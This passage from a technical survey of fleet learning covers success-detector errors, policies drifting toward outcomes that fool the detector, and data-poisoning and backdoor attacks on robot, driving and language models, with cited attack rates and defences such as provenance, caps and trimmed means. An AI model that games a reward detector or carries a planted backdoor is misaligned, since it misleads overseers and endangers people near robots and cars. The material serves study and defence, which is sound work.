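Of the remedies, only deliberate variation yields data on situations the fleet has been avoiding. Ankile and colleagues start some episodes exactly where the policy last failed and the rest in the least explored positions. In the nut-placing simulation, this gave 92.7% success after one round, against 85.7% for random starts. Spreading the starts evenly gave 89.6%, so better coverage accounts for more than half of the gain. On three real tasks, their full collection method added 6.0 to 11.7 percentage points to imitation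 learning, averaged over all rounds.

That method also changes what the operator demonstrates. A correction that begins after a robot has dropped a pen shows how to pick it up, but not how to avoid dropping it. The operator therefore resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the same starting point. On a pen-insertion task, success after one round was 38% with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them, though the difference had disappeared by the second round.

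All this depends on someone placing the objects, which few customers will do. Grislain and colleagues avoid some of the work by starting each new task with the objects wherever the last one left them, which produces arrangements that a standard reset never would. Robots can also vary their own movements. *SOE* (2025) lists safe exploration, a high success rate and few attempts among the aims of self-improvement. Vehicle fleets have to do most of this exploring in simulation, because a car can't safely try an unusual path past a cyclist the way a robot can try an unusual grip on a juice carton.

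## Errors in automatic labels and success detection

To learn from its own attempts, a fleet needs a record of which ones succeeded. In CEL's 96-robot run, operators marked every episode by hand. CEL copies only successes, so one wrong mark can add a badly fitted lid to its examples. Operators can also mark episodes late, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives as one reason why the search for similar successes ignores the last third of a second of a failed episode.

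LWD also learned from success and failure labels, but Wang and colleagues don't specify who or what assigned them during online training. The system in *SOP* needs outcome labels mainly when it trains with RECAP rather than HG-DAgger. In both systems, the people standing by to take over could also have judged the outcomes.

A fleet in fifty supermarkets would not have an operator beside every robot, so it would need a success detector, a model or rule that automatically decides whether an episode succeeded. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) estimates a computing cost of $0.19 per 1,000 judgements, so one graphics processor could judge all 9,834 episodes from the 96-robot run in about 42 minutes for less than $2, not counting the cost of handling the video. How often the detector is wrong, and about what, is a harder problem than the cost of running it.

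### Kinds of label and kinds of error

An outcome label records whether a whole episode succeeded. A progress estimate measures how close the robot is at a given moment to finishing its task. A scene label describes what is present, such as the position of a cyclist. Manipulation fleets depend mostly on outcome labels and progress estimates, and vehicle fleets also need scene labels.

Write $p$ for the policy's true success rate, $a$ for the share of successes that the detector accepts, and $b$ for the share of failures that it accepts. The false positive rate is $b$ and the false negative rate is $1-a$. The detector then reports a success rate of

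$$\hat{p} = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

An error is random if it is equally likely whatever the robot did. Suppose one grip succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, and an operator mislabels one episode in ten at random. The recorded rates are 74% and 66%. Both are wrong, but the better grip still has the higher rate, and more data makes the comparison more reliable.

A systematic error is more common in particular situations or movements. Suppose the worse grip often leaves a carton leaning against the back of the shelf, where it looks upright, and the detector accepts half of that grip's failures. The worse grip now scores 85%, above the better grip's unchanged 80%. More data makes the learner more likely to choose the worse grip.

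### How success detectors work

One way to detect success automatically is to train a classifier on labelled episodes. RoboJev is a vision-language model that Chen trained further on 52,598 episodes. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced images from the main camera and the final image from any other cameras. It then estimates the probability that the task was complete at the end, though it can miss a brief spill that happens between images.

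A simpler approach is to show a general vision-language model the recording and ask whether the robot succeeded. The model needs no robot-specific training, but its accuracy depends on the wording of the question and the cut-off for counting a success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a direct yes-or-no question produced too many false successes. Accepting an episode only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors.

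A steps-to-go predictor estimates how many more time steps the robot needs. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained one on demonstrations, in which the true number of remaining steps is known. If $d(o,g)$ is the expected number of steps from camera view $o$ to goal $g$, the reward for one step is

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

and the episode counts as a success once $d$ falls below a small threshold. For example, if a robot moves a carton closer to the shelf and the prediction falls from 40 steps to 38, the reward is 2. If the carton then slips and the prediction jumps to 70, the reward is −32. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the first prediction minus the last, so a robot gains nothing overall by dropping a carton and picking it up again.

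Ghasemipour and colleagues found this much more reliable than training the model to classify tasks as done or not done. They used it on three or four real robot arms that pushed blocks around a table. About 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from roughly 62% to 87%, while one person monitored all the arms. A frozen copy of the model judged success, so training the policy could not change how success was judged, but any blind spots in the copy would also remain.

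### What the benchmarks found

Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a detector accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Chen compared detectors on 268 attempts by the SO-101, a type of arm in RoboJev's training data, and on 459 attempts from laboratories that were not in that data.

| Detector | SO-101 arm | Unseen laboratories |
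|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The last three models saw only four images per attempt, so the table doesn't rank them fairly against RoboJev. The drop in scores from the first column to the second is more informative. The general models had no special training on either set, so the second set is probably harder. But robot training gave RoboJev a seven-point advantage over its starting model on the familiar arm and no advantage elsewhere.

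*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. All five models built specifically to detect robot failures scored lower than the general models they were based on, two of them by less than half a percentage point. No detector exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on close contact between parts, where a peg that stops just short of its hole differs from an inserted one by only a few dozen pixels.

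Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a detector tends to accept failures or reject successes. On 60 attempts in FailBench, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures (a false positive rate of 0%) but also 28 of the 30 successes (a false negative rate of 93%). Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but nearly 80% of their test cases were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

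Other detectors err in the opposite direction, accepting failures as successes. RoboReward-8B ranked first on its developers' own benchmark (*RoboReward*, 2026) but accepted all 30 staged kitchen failures in FailBench. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 in the main comparison and 13 in a rerun. The samples are small and the failures were staged, so these results don't establish the error rate a shop could expect.

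Navasardyan and colleagues also informally read the reasoning behind a small share of the errors made by Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the better models. They found that it tended to default to success unless something proved failure. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stayed empty, but the model's output described the apple as clearly visible inside. In another, one camera made it look as if a gripper held some grapes, while two others showed them on the table, and the model labeled the attempt a success. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, because the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

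### Why new and hard tasks get the worst labels

The share of failures in the set of accepted episodes depends on the policy as well as on the detector:

$$\text{share of failures} = \frac{b\,(1-p)}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. If the policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 855 successes and 20 failures, so 2.3% of the attempts it labels as successes are failures. If the policy succeeds in only 400 attempts, the detector accepts 380 successes and 120 failures, and the share rises to 24%. At a success rate of 10%, it would be 65%. The detector's error rates are the same in all three cases, but a policy that fails more often gives it more failures to accept by mistake.

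A low average error rate can hide a high error rate on hard episodes. In the earlier example, the policy succeeded in 95% of 800 easy episodes and 40% of 200 hard ones. The detector would accept 830 episodes, of which 32, or 3.9%, would be failures. But 24 of those failures would be among the 100 accepted hard episodes, and the fleet most needs to learn from hard episodes.

The detector also makes a weak policy look better than it is. It would measure a policy that succeeds 40% of the time at 50%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time at 65%, so an improvement of 20 points would look like 15. An operator who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct the average with $p = (\hat{p}-b)/(a-b)$, but this doesn't show which episodes are mislabeled.

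A stricter threshold can help. If it lowered the acceptance rates to 80% for successes and 5% for failures, the 40% policy would yield 320 successes and 30 failures, and the share of failures would fall to 8.6%. It would also discard 60 more successes, which are likely to include unusual ones with lower confidence scores. Losing these would narrow the training data further.

CEL could be especially sensitive to false successes, because it favours successes that resemble a recent failure. If a detector marked a failed lid as a success, it would look very similar to other failed lids, so the search might choose it as an example of how to avoid failure.

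### When the policy learns what the detector accepts

A systematic error can grow from one round of training to the next. Suppose a robot shelves 40% of its cartons properly, leaves 10% leaning so they only look shelved, and drops the rest. The detector accepts 90% of the proper placements, 99% of the leaning ones and none of the drops. If each new policy reproduces the mix of accepted episodes from the round before, the share of leaning cartons rises every round.

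After one round, 78% of placements are proper and 22% are leaning. The ratio of leaning to proper placements then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, each round. After ten rounds, only 61% are proper. But the success rate that the detector reports has risen from 92% after the first round to 93.5% after the tenth, so the policy would still seem to be improving to anyone watching only that number.

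Reinforcement learning could pick up labelling errors faster than copying does, because it changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. *RoboReward* gives examples of scoring errors that such a policy might exploit. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put it, so training on those scores would do little to teach a policy to release the toy. It also gave full marks for opening a drawer that was still closed, and two out of five to a robot that had opened one.

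These errors were made in judging finished recordings. Chen warns that a robot's controller could exploit errors in the reward, but has not measured how RoboJev's rewards affect policy learning. The block-pushing experiment shows that a learned reward can produce large real gains, though the task may have been favourable because a camera above a table can see where every block ends up. In the same study's simulated peg insertion, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of its socket, so the researchers added a reward that the simulator gave only when it had.

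### Labels from older models and from drivers

Vehicle fleets have a related problem with scene labels, which software often produces offline. Suppose an older model labels 1,000 cyclists and misses 30, all of them towing trailers. A new model trained on those labels learns to treat cyclists with trailers as background. If the test set uses the same labels, a new model that copies the older one exactly will get a perfect score, and one that finds 20 of the missing cyclists will have them counted as 20 false alarms.

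Agreement between several older models only partly protects against label errors. For some of RoboJev's training data, Chen used labels on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with high confidence, and discarded those that Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted where its answer was available. Chen acknowledges that this cannot remove errors the models share.

A driver's takeover can provide a label from outside the software, but its meaning is unclear. The driver may have prevented a collision, wanted a different lane, or lost patience behind a bus. If the policy makes a mistake that requires a takeover once every 1,000 miles, and drivers take over for other reasons once every 100 miles, only one takeover in 11 marks a mistake. The timing is also uncertain, because the mistake may have begun several seconds before the driver reacted. The lack of a takeover doesn't prove that the policy drove well,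 since the driver may not have noticed a problem.

Even when a takeover was clearly necessary, the training method has to assign credit to the actions before and during it. LWD gives the human part of an episode the same final label as the rest. If an operator catches a slipping carton and shelves it, the whole episode counts as a success, including the bad grip. The critic could then learn to assign a high value to a slipping carton, because people usually rescue it. Wang and colleagues' version of RECAP instead treats every human correction as good, even one that made things worse. Recording the reason for each takeover would help with both problems, but somebody has to ask the driver or review the clip.

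### Checks and their costs

The most direct check is for people to audit a random sample. If they examine 300 accepted episodes and find no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 1% of the accepted set. At a minute per episode, this takes five hours. Each task needs its own sample, because an average over all tasks would hide higher error rates on the hard ones. The auditors also need to check rejected episodes to see which successes the learner is missing.

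A recording doesn't always show whether the robot succeeded. When one person labelled 200 robot videos for Chen's tests, 65 were too unclear to judge. Chen left them out of the accuracy figures, but a working fleet would still have to handle such episodes. It is probably safest not to train on them as either successes or failures.

People can use disagreement between detectors to find doubtful cases. In FailBench, the detectors mostly made different mistakes, but a majority vote of the best three scored only 78%, against 76% for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On contact-heavy assembly, the vote scored 55%. Having a person review disagreements may be a better use of the extra detectors than majority voting. This would still miss some errors because, apart from two detectors that nearly always answered "failure", all 11 were wrong about the same 59 attempts.

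Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. Confidence scores also need checking. RoboJev's predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 in unseen laboratories. A threshold chosen at one site could therefore let through a different share of failures at another, so the operator would need some labelled episodes from each new kind of site.

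Physical sensors can confirm outcomes that cameras can't. A switch at the bottom of a socket could confirm that a peg is fully in, and a scale under a shelf could confirm that a carton is there, though not that it is upright. Robots may already have useful sensors. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but none of the 13 detectors used those recordings. Adding a switch or a scale means installing and maintaining it at every site, and each one checks only a narrow condition.

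Later events can also expose a false success, as when shop staff find a fallen carton an hour after the robot left, or a customer returns a phone box with no charger in it. This evidence doesn't depend on the detector, but it arrives slowly and people report only some failures. In one eight-hour LWD run, a new episode typically became available for training 41 seconds after the robot produced it, so the policy could learn from a false success long before anyone found the carton. To use the late report, the operator would have to trace the carton to its episode, correct the label and retrain from a version of the policy that had not learned from the false label.

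## Poisoning a fleet by manipulating what its robots experience

The labelling errors described so far are accidents, but someone could cause them on purpose, for example by reporting badly shelved cartons as successes. Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data or model changes so that the trained policy misbehaves.

Poisoning differs from fooling a policy at run time, where an attacker gives a trained policy an input it handles incorrectly, such as a printed pattern on a carton. The policy's weights stay the same, and the effect ends when somebody removes the pattern. Poisoning also differs from tampering with the update channel, where an attacker replaces a release on its way to the machines. Signing releases protects against that replacement but not against poisoning, because the operator itself trains, approves and signs the poisoned policy.

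### How an attacker could get in

Staging a scene is the attack that needs the least access, because anyone who can stand near a robot or drive near a car can arrange what its cameras record. But the policy still determines the robot's or car's movements, and the operator's software determines whether the recording is uploaded and how it is labelled. The selection and labelling steps should catch staged scenes, for example by waiting until similar events arrive from unrelated places. Tesla's 2016 list of harmless bridges had such a rule.

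A dishonest user has more influence if they are allowed to take over from the robot or rate its work. HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the user's movements during a takeover, and a false rating can turn a failure into an example to copy. The labelling step should catch this by comparing each user's corrections and ratings with other people's in similar situations.

To compromise a machine, an attacker has to break into its computer, which is easier for the machine's owner. The attacker could then make it upload fabricated images and movements. The operator should compare recordings with the operator's own records when they arrive. In CEL's 96-robot experiment, cloud servers computed the movements, so a compromised robot could not easily have uploaded false ones.

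In federated training, a participant can send any numbers as its model update, without computing them from recordings. The server has to catch this when it combines the updates. Under plain federated averaging, a single participant can overwrite the shared model by scaling up its own update (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026, *Beyond Corner Patches*).

Most published experiments assume an attacker who can edit recordings before supplying them, which is more control than a customer staging scenes would have.

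### Damage that shows and damage that waits for a cue

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate in everyday situations. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, study vehicles that jointly train a model to recognise road surfaces from camera images. If some vehicles label slippery roads as good, cars using the shared model could drive too fast. An operator that tested the model on its own correctly labelled pictures of slippery roads would see the drop in accuracy before release.

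A backdoor is harder to find. The policy behaves normally until a particular cue appears, such as an object or a word, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. If the cue turns up by chance in one of every 100,000 episodes, a test of 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of not containing it. Even if the cue did appear once, the operator would see only one more failure among 10,000 episodes.

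Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested this in a simulated car-racing game. They put a small red square on 2.31% of the dataset's images, all from moments when the demonstrator accelerated, and left every recorded action unchanged. The resulting policy scored 839 in normal driving, compared with 841 without poisoning, but it accelerated in 96% of images that contained the square, up from 31%.

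Even a test that included the square might have missed the problem. Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the score only from 833 to 795. Showing it at moments when the policy was nearly certain it should do something else lowered the score to about −4,700.

This attack resembles a staged scene, because a bystander can also change what a camera sees without changing what the driver does. But Kalra and colleagues edited the images digitally, so their square looked the same every time, whereas a real object's appearance would vary with distance and light.

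### Backdoors in robot policies

Several studies have tested backdoors on physical robot arms. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a small VLA to place a Lego brick on a square, but to stop working when the instruction contained a made-up word. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, made two industrial arms drop a part mid-lift when a common workshop object was in view. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tried to make robots complete a different task from the one in the instruction.

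| Study | Robot | Data corrupted | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | none (racing game) | 2.31% | score of 839, against 841 unpoisoned | accelerated in 96% of images |
| Bühler and Schutera | SO-101 arm | 3 episodes added to 320 | about 50% success, as without poisoning | 0% success |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | FANUC and xArm 6 arms | 5 episodes (10%) | 8 to 10 successes in 10 | attack worked 8 to 10 times in 10 |
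| Huang and colleagues, four VLAs | none (simulation) | 1% | 87.4% success, against 91.2% unpoisoned | 78.2% completed the attacker's task |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 | PiPER arm | 2 episodes per 200 clean ones | 60.0% success, against 62.5% unpoisoned | 57.5% completed the attacker's task |

On the PiPER arm, the cue also made the robot fail its assigned task in 72 of 80 attempts, which means that many attacks disrupted the robot's work even when they missed their goal. Cues can be ordinary objects. In a physical demonstration from *TMT* (2026), a robot told to put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife instead when an eggplant was on the table.

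Bühler and Schutera found that even one poisoned episode cut success with the made-up word to 6.7%. But poisoning caused only part of that drop. The word also cut the unpoisoned policy's success to 27.8%, presumably because it was unfamiliar.

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls how the policy is trained, which a customer could not do. They compared their method with two older attacks that mix the same 1% of poisoned data into ordinary training, as a fleet's learner would. The more successful of the two completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of simulated episodes. But both made the robot fail its own task in about 80% of episodes with the cue, compared with 13% for unpoisoned policies. It is apparently much easier to make a robot fail on cue than to make it do something specific.

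A safety monitor wouldn't necessarily stop either. As Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue, a robot can drop a part or insert a battery backwards without exceeding any limit on speed or force.

Driving models can contain backdoors too. *BadDreamer* (2026) corrupted 2.5% to 5% of the training data for a world model, which predicts how a traffic scene will develop. The model learned to omit delivery riders with yellow helmets from its predictions. The attack affected the planned path in up to 86.2% of cases, while ordinary predictions stayed about as accurate as before. A rider in blue also triggered the backdoor in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%.

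Such false activations give an operator a chance to discover a backdoor. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes an attack that uses the movements of other cars as the cue. A policy meant to react to two cars passing together also reacted to one, but the paper shows that an attacker can reduce these false activations with additional training examples.

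### Can one customer corrupt a whole fleet?

In a large fleet, honest data dilute one customer's contribution. One robot among 96 supplies about 1% of the data, roughly the share that was enough to poison Bühler and Schutera's robot arm. One car among Tesla's 1.3 million supplies less than 0.0001%, so an attacker would need 13,000 cars to reach 1%.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that backdooring a language model took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the 96-robot run, each robot produced about 102 episodes in a day. If robot policies behave like that language model, one robot could supply enough poisoned episodes regardless of fleet size. Bühler and Schutera call this an open question, and their own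 test used only one size of clean dataset.

Federated learning experiments give some support to the idea that honest participants dilute an attacker's influence. In *XFED* (2026), damage to a model trained by 10,000 simulated clients grew as the malicious share rose from 1% to 30%. Even the 1% case involved 100 attackers. The server picked 100 clients for each round, so a lone attacker would take part in only about one round in a hundred.

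A staged scene has no effect unless it fires a trigger, and outsiders usually don't know what the triggers are. But a trigger for unusual events can greatly increase the influence of someone who stages them. Suppose 100 robots each upload 20 clips a day. If one customer stages 200 extra events in a day and each one fires a trigger, that customer's robot supplies 220 of the day's 2,200 clips, or 10% instead of 1%.

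The training method can increase this influence further. If a dishonest rating put a false success among the examples that CEL retrieves after a failure, that example's share of training could rise from 0.1% to about 4% after ten similar failures in a row.

Human review limits this attack. Watching all 2,200 clips would take about 37 hours at a minute each, but reviewers who watched a random tenth would see about 20 of the staged ones, all from the same shop. They should become suspicious if those clips look odd. Review might not help against an attack like Kalra and colleagues', where every recorded action is correct.

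Reviewers can also approve clips that cause harm later. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) altered safe-looking recordings too slightly for a person to notice. When a world model used these recordings to generate more training data, it produced dangerous demonstrations. The researchers assume the attacker has full access to the world model, which is realistic when the operator uses a public one.

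Frequent retraining, as in LWD, leaves little time for review. It also lets an attacker see sooner whether an attempt has worked. Later training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but slowly. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tests, 5,000 further training steps reduced the attack's success from 86.4% to 73.4%, and success on ordinary tasks from 95.2% to 90.2%. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors designed to survive a user's clean fine-tuning. A fleet that keeps its old recordings may also continue to train on the poisoned ones.

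The claim is therefore plausible for a small robot fleet that labels its data automatically, favours rare events and retrains without review. For a fleet of a million cars, it rests mainly on an analogy with language models. None of these experiments corrupted a fleet solely by staging what its robots experienced.

None of these studies reports a real case of someone poisoning a working fleet. The closest example Bühler and Schutera cite is of text planted across the internet affecting the behaviour of the chatbot Grok. The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because an operator could mistake a backdoor's effects for ordinary failures.

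### Provenance and limits on each source

Provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from, including the machine, the software version and the person who labelled or corrected it. If a shop turns out to have staged events, the operator can find every clip from that shop and retrain without them. Generated data need the same record so that the operator can trace a dangerous demonstration produced by a world model back to the altered recording.

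Verifying where an update came from doesn't show that its source is honest. In *Poster: FedWM-Guard*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) propose signatures and a cap on each vehicle's influence for federated driving models, but state that these establish "provenance and influence bounds, not benign intent".

A cap works best against a single attacker. If no robot may supply more than 2% of the training set, the customer in the example gets about 40 clips into it instead of 220. Those 40 could still be enough, since Bühler and Schutera needed three. Someone with several robots or accounts could also spread the clips among them. The cap would also limit an honest shop that was the only one stocking glass bottles, so an operator would need a way to raise it after review.

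### Filtering out what looks unusual

Software can also search the data for examples that don't fit, but this can discard many clean examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a test on a dataset of paired images and text in which a quarter of the data was poisoned. The filter removed all the poisoned examples, along with a third of the clean ones. Filtering can also miss small sets of poisoned examples, which are what a single customer would probably produce.

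Another approach is to compare new data with examples that people have verified. In *SAGE* (2026), a classifier that worked this way was 73.5% accurate with 200 verified images covering 100 kinds of object. With 22 images, which left most kinds uncovered, its accuracy fell to 51.7%. A fleet operator would have many verified examples of ordinary cartons and few or none of the rarest events.

Filters can also run on the robot, after training. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used software to remove suspicious objects outside the work area from the camera image before the policy received it. With the cue present, the robot then completed its task in all five trials, whereas after fine-tuning on clean data it completed none. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reduced attack success without retraining, by finding small image regions that disturb the policy's internal activity. Neither method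 is designed for a spoken or written cue, and the first would miss a mark on the carton itself.

In federated training, the server has only the model changes to filter. Robust aggregation means combining them in a way that limits the effect of extreme values. The trimmed mean does this separately for each weight. The server sorts the proposed changes from smallest to largest, discards the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest, and averages the rest:

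$$\bar{x}_{\text{trim}} = \frac{1}{N-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{N-k} x_{(i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of machines and $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest change. Suppose nine honest cars send changes of 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12 for one weight, and an attacker sends 5.00. The plain average is 0.59, nearly six times the honest cars' average of 0.10. With $k = 1$, the server discards 0.08 and 5.00, and the average of the rest is 0.1025.

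If two of the ten cars worked together, one of their values would remain after trimming. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports the same limit for its own design, which guarantees nothing once attackers exceed the share it can tolerate. An attacker can also avoid extreme values. Herath and colleagues trained a backdoor into a traffic-sign classifier, triggered by a small blue symbol above a stop sign, while keeping the malicious changes close to the existing shared model. When 10% to 20% of clients were malicious, the backdoor still worked under the trimmed mean and several more elaborate methods, and accuracy on normal signs stayed high.

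The trimmed mean can also discard the corrections a fleet most needs. Suppose the tenth car is honest and proposes 0.50 because it is the only one that has driven in snow. The plain average would be 0.14, but the trimmed mean is 0.1025, the same as with the attacker, so the snow car's larger correction is lost. The server has only the proposed values, so it cannot tell whether an outlier comes from an attack or a rare experience.

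Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) list this among their open problems. They propose a system, not yet tested, that would judge each car's change mainly by how it affects predictions in a set of hidden driving scenarios. The server would have to see individual changes, which secure aggregation prevents. It would also need a snow scenario in the set to recognise the snow car's change as an improvement.

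## Why a fleet-wide behaviour change differs from one robot learning

Losing the snow car's correction affects every car in the fleet, as does a poisoned update. Over many years, fifty supermarket robots that learned separately might spill as much milk as fifty with a shared policy. But if version 8 of the shared policy squeezed milk cartons too hard, all fifty shops would have spilled milk in the same week.

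### The argument and its premises

The argument that a shared policy leads to correlated failures has three premises:

1. The machines share one policy.
2. The policy gives similar outputs for similar inputs.
3. The situation that triggers a fault recurs across the fleet.

If all three premises hold, a fault that appears on one machine will appear on others. It will keep recurring until the operator changes the release or keeps the machines out of the situation that triggers it. In real fleets, each premise holds only partly.

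Machines in a fleet don't always run the same software version. Waymo took 12 days to install one fix across its fleet in November 2025, and during that time two of its cars could have reacted differently to the same school bus. Hardware also varies, which may be why some of AgiBot's 96 robots did much better than others with the same policy.

A shared fault makes every machine more likely to fail in a certain situation, but it doesn't mean that every machine will. A neural network's output can change sharply after a small change in its input, and some policies, such as LWD's, start each movement from random numbers.

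The third premise depends on how much the fleet operates. When the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The regulator judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, based on that mileage and its discussions with Waymo about a single incident. A situation that occurs once every 100,000 miles would come up 20 times a week in that fleet, while someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in eight years. These averages assume that situations are spread evenly, but some are local or seasonal, such as floods, and school buses mostly run during term.

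NHTSA later asked Waymo for the data needed to test these premises. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked which software version each car was running at the time of each incident, how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, and whether the software handled them differently in different places.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose 3,000 vehicles each have a 1% chance of failing on the first snowy day of the year. If the failures are independent, the average number is 30 and the standard deviation is

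$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)} = \sqrt{3000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 5.4$$

so the operator can expect between about 14 and 46 failures nearly every time.

If the failures all share one cause, such as a policy that either copes with snow or doesn't, the average is still 30 failures. But there is a 99% chance that no vehicles fail and a 1% chance that all 3,000 do.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Write $r$ for the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the total is the sum of $N$ individual variances, each $p(1-p)$, and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each $r\,p(1-p)$:

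$$\mathrm{Var} = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\,r]$$

| Correlation $r$ | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 10.9 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 298.5 |

A correlation of 0.001 would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two cars, but it doubles the standard deviation because each car is correlated with 2,999 others.

A larger fleet doesn't average this away. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the share of the fleet that fails, and as $N$ grows, the standard deviation of that share approaches

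$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\,r}$$

With independent failures, the limit is zero, so a large fleet's failure rate is very predictable. With $r = 0.01$, the limit is about one percentage point. A fleet of 3,000 cars is already about at that limit, so adding 300,000 more would hardly make its failure rate more predictable.

### Common causes and monoculture

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail because of the same event or defect. They worry about it mainly where one component is supposed to back up another. Suppose a plant has a main pump and a backup, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as the wrong lubricant, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, which is 100 times as often.

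In the same model, a fleet's good record can be misleading. Suppose a tenth of each vehicle's 1% chance of failing on a snowy day comes from a cause that affects all 3,000 vehicles at once. The whole fleet then fails on about one snowy day in 1,000. On each of the other snowy days, about 27 vehicles fail, which looks slightly better than the true average of 30. After 500 snowy days, an operator would have a 61% chance of never having seen the whole fleet fail.

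The shared cause could also be a map, a mobile network or the staff who help cars remotely, and retraining the policy would not fix a problem with any of these.

A related idea is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same algorithm. The usual worry is more about who suffers the errors than how many there are. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, someone it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. On the road, suppose that 1% of encounters between cars and pedestrians go wrong and that each pedestrian has 100 encounters a year. With many different drivers, about 63% of pedestrians would have at least one bad encounter, and hardly anyone would have more than four or five. With one policy that always fails to recognise the same 1% of people, perhaps because they use an unusual kind of wheelchair, the total number of bad encounters would be the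 same, but those people would have 100 each and everyone else would have none.

A monoculture can also extend beyond one company. Two robot makers that start from the same pretrained model could inherit the same weakness, and neither could repair the other's robots. None of the incidents below spread from one company to another, so this risk remains hypothetical here.

### Regressions, shared gaps and shared reactions

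Fleet-wide faults differ in how they arise and what fixes them. A regression appears with a new release, so going back to the old one should remove it. A shared gap is a situation that no release so far handles correctly, so there is no good version to go back to. A shared reaction is a response that does little harm from one machine but causes trouble when many machines make it at once. Fixing it may take extra staff or a limit on the number of machines in one place, rather than a better policy.

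| Incident | Kind of fault | Vehicles covered | Did learning from field data cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Regression | 3,067 | Unknown |
| Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3, 2021 | Regression | About 11,700 | No, a communication error did |
| Waymo and flooded roads, 2026 | Probably a shared gap | 3,791 | Unknown |
| Waymo and closed freeways, 2026 | Probably a shared gap | 3,871 | Unknown |
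| Waymo and the San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Shared reaction | No recall | No evidence that it did |

These incidents are therefore evidence about what happens when many vehicles share software, and only indirectly about fleet learning. Any shared release can cause correlated failures, whether programmers wrote the change or a training run produced it. Fleet learning also lets faults enter through the data and gives operators a reason to change the policy more often.

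### School buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, describes how the company's cars came to break this rule.

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a software update with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

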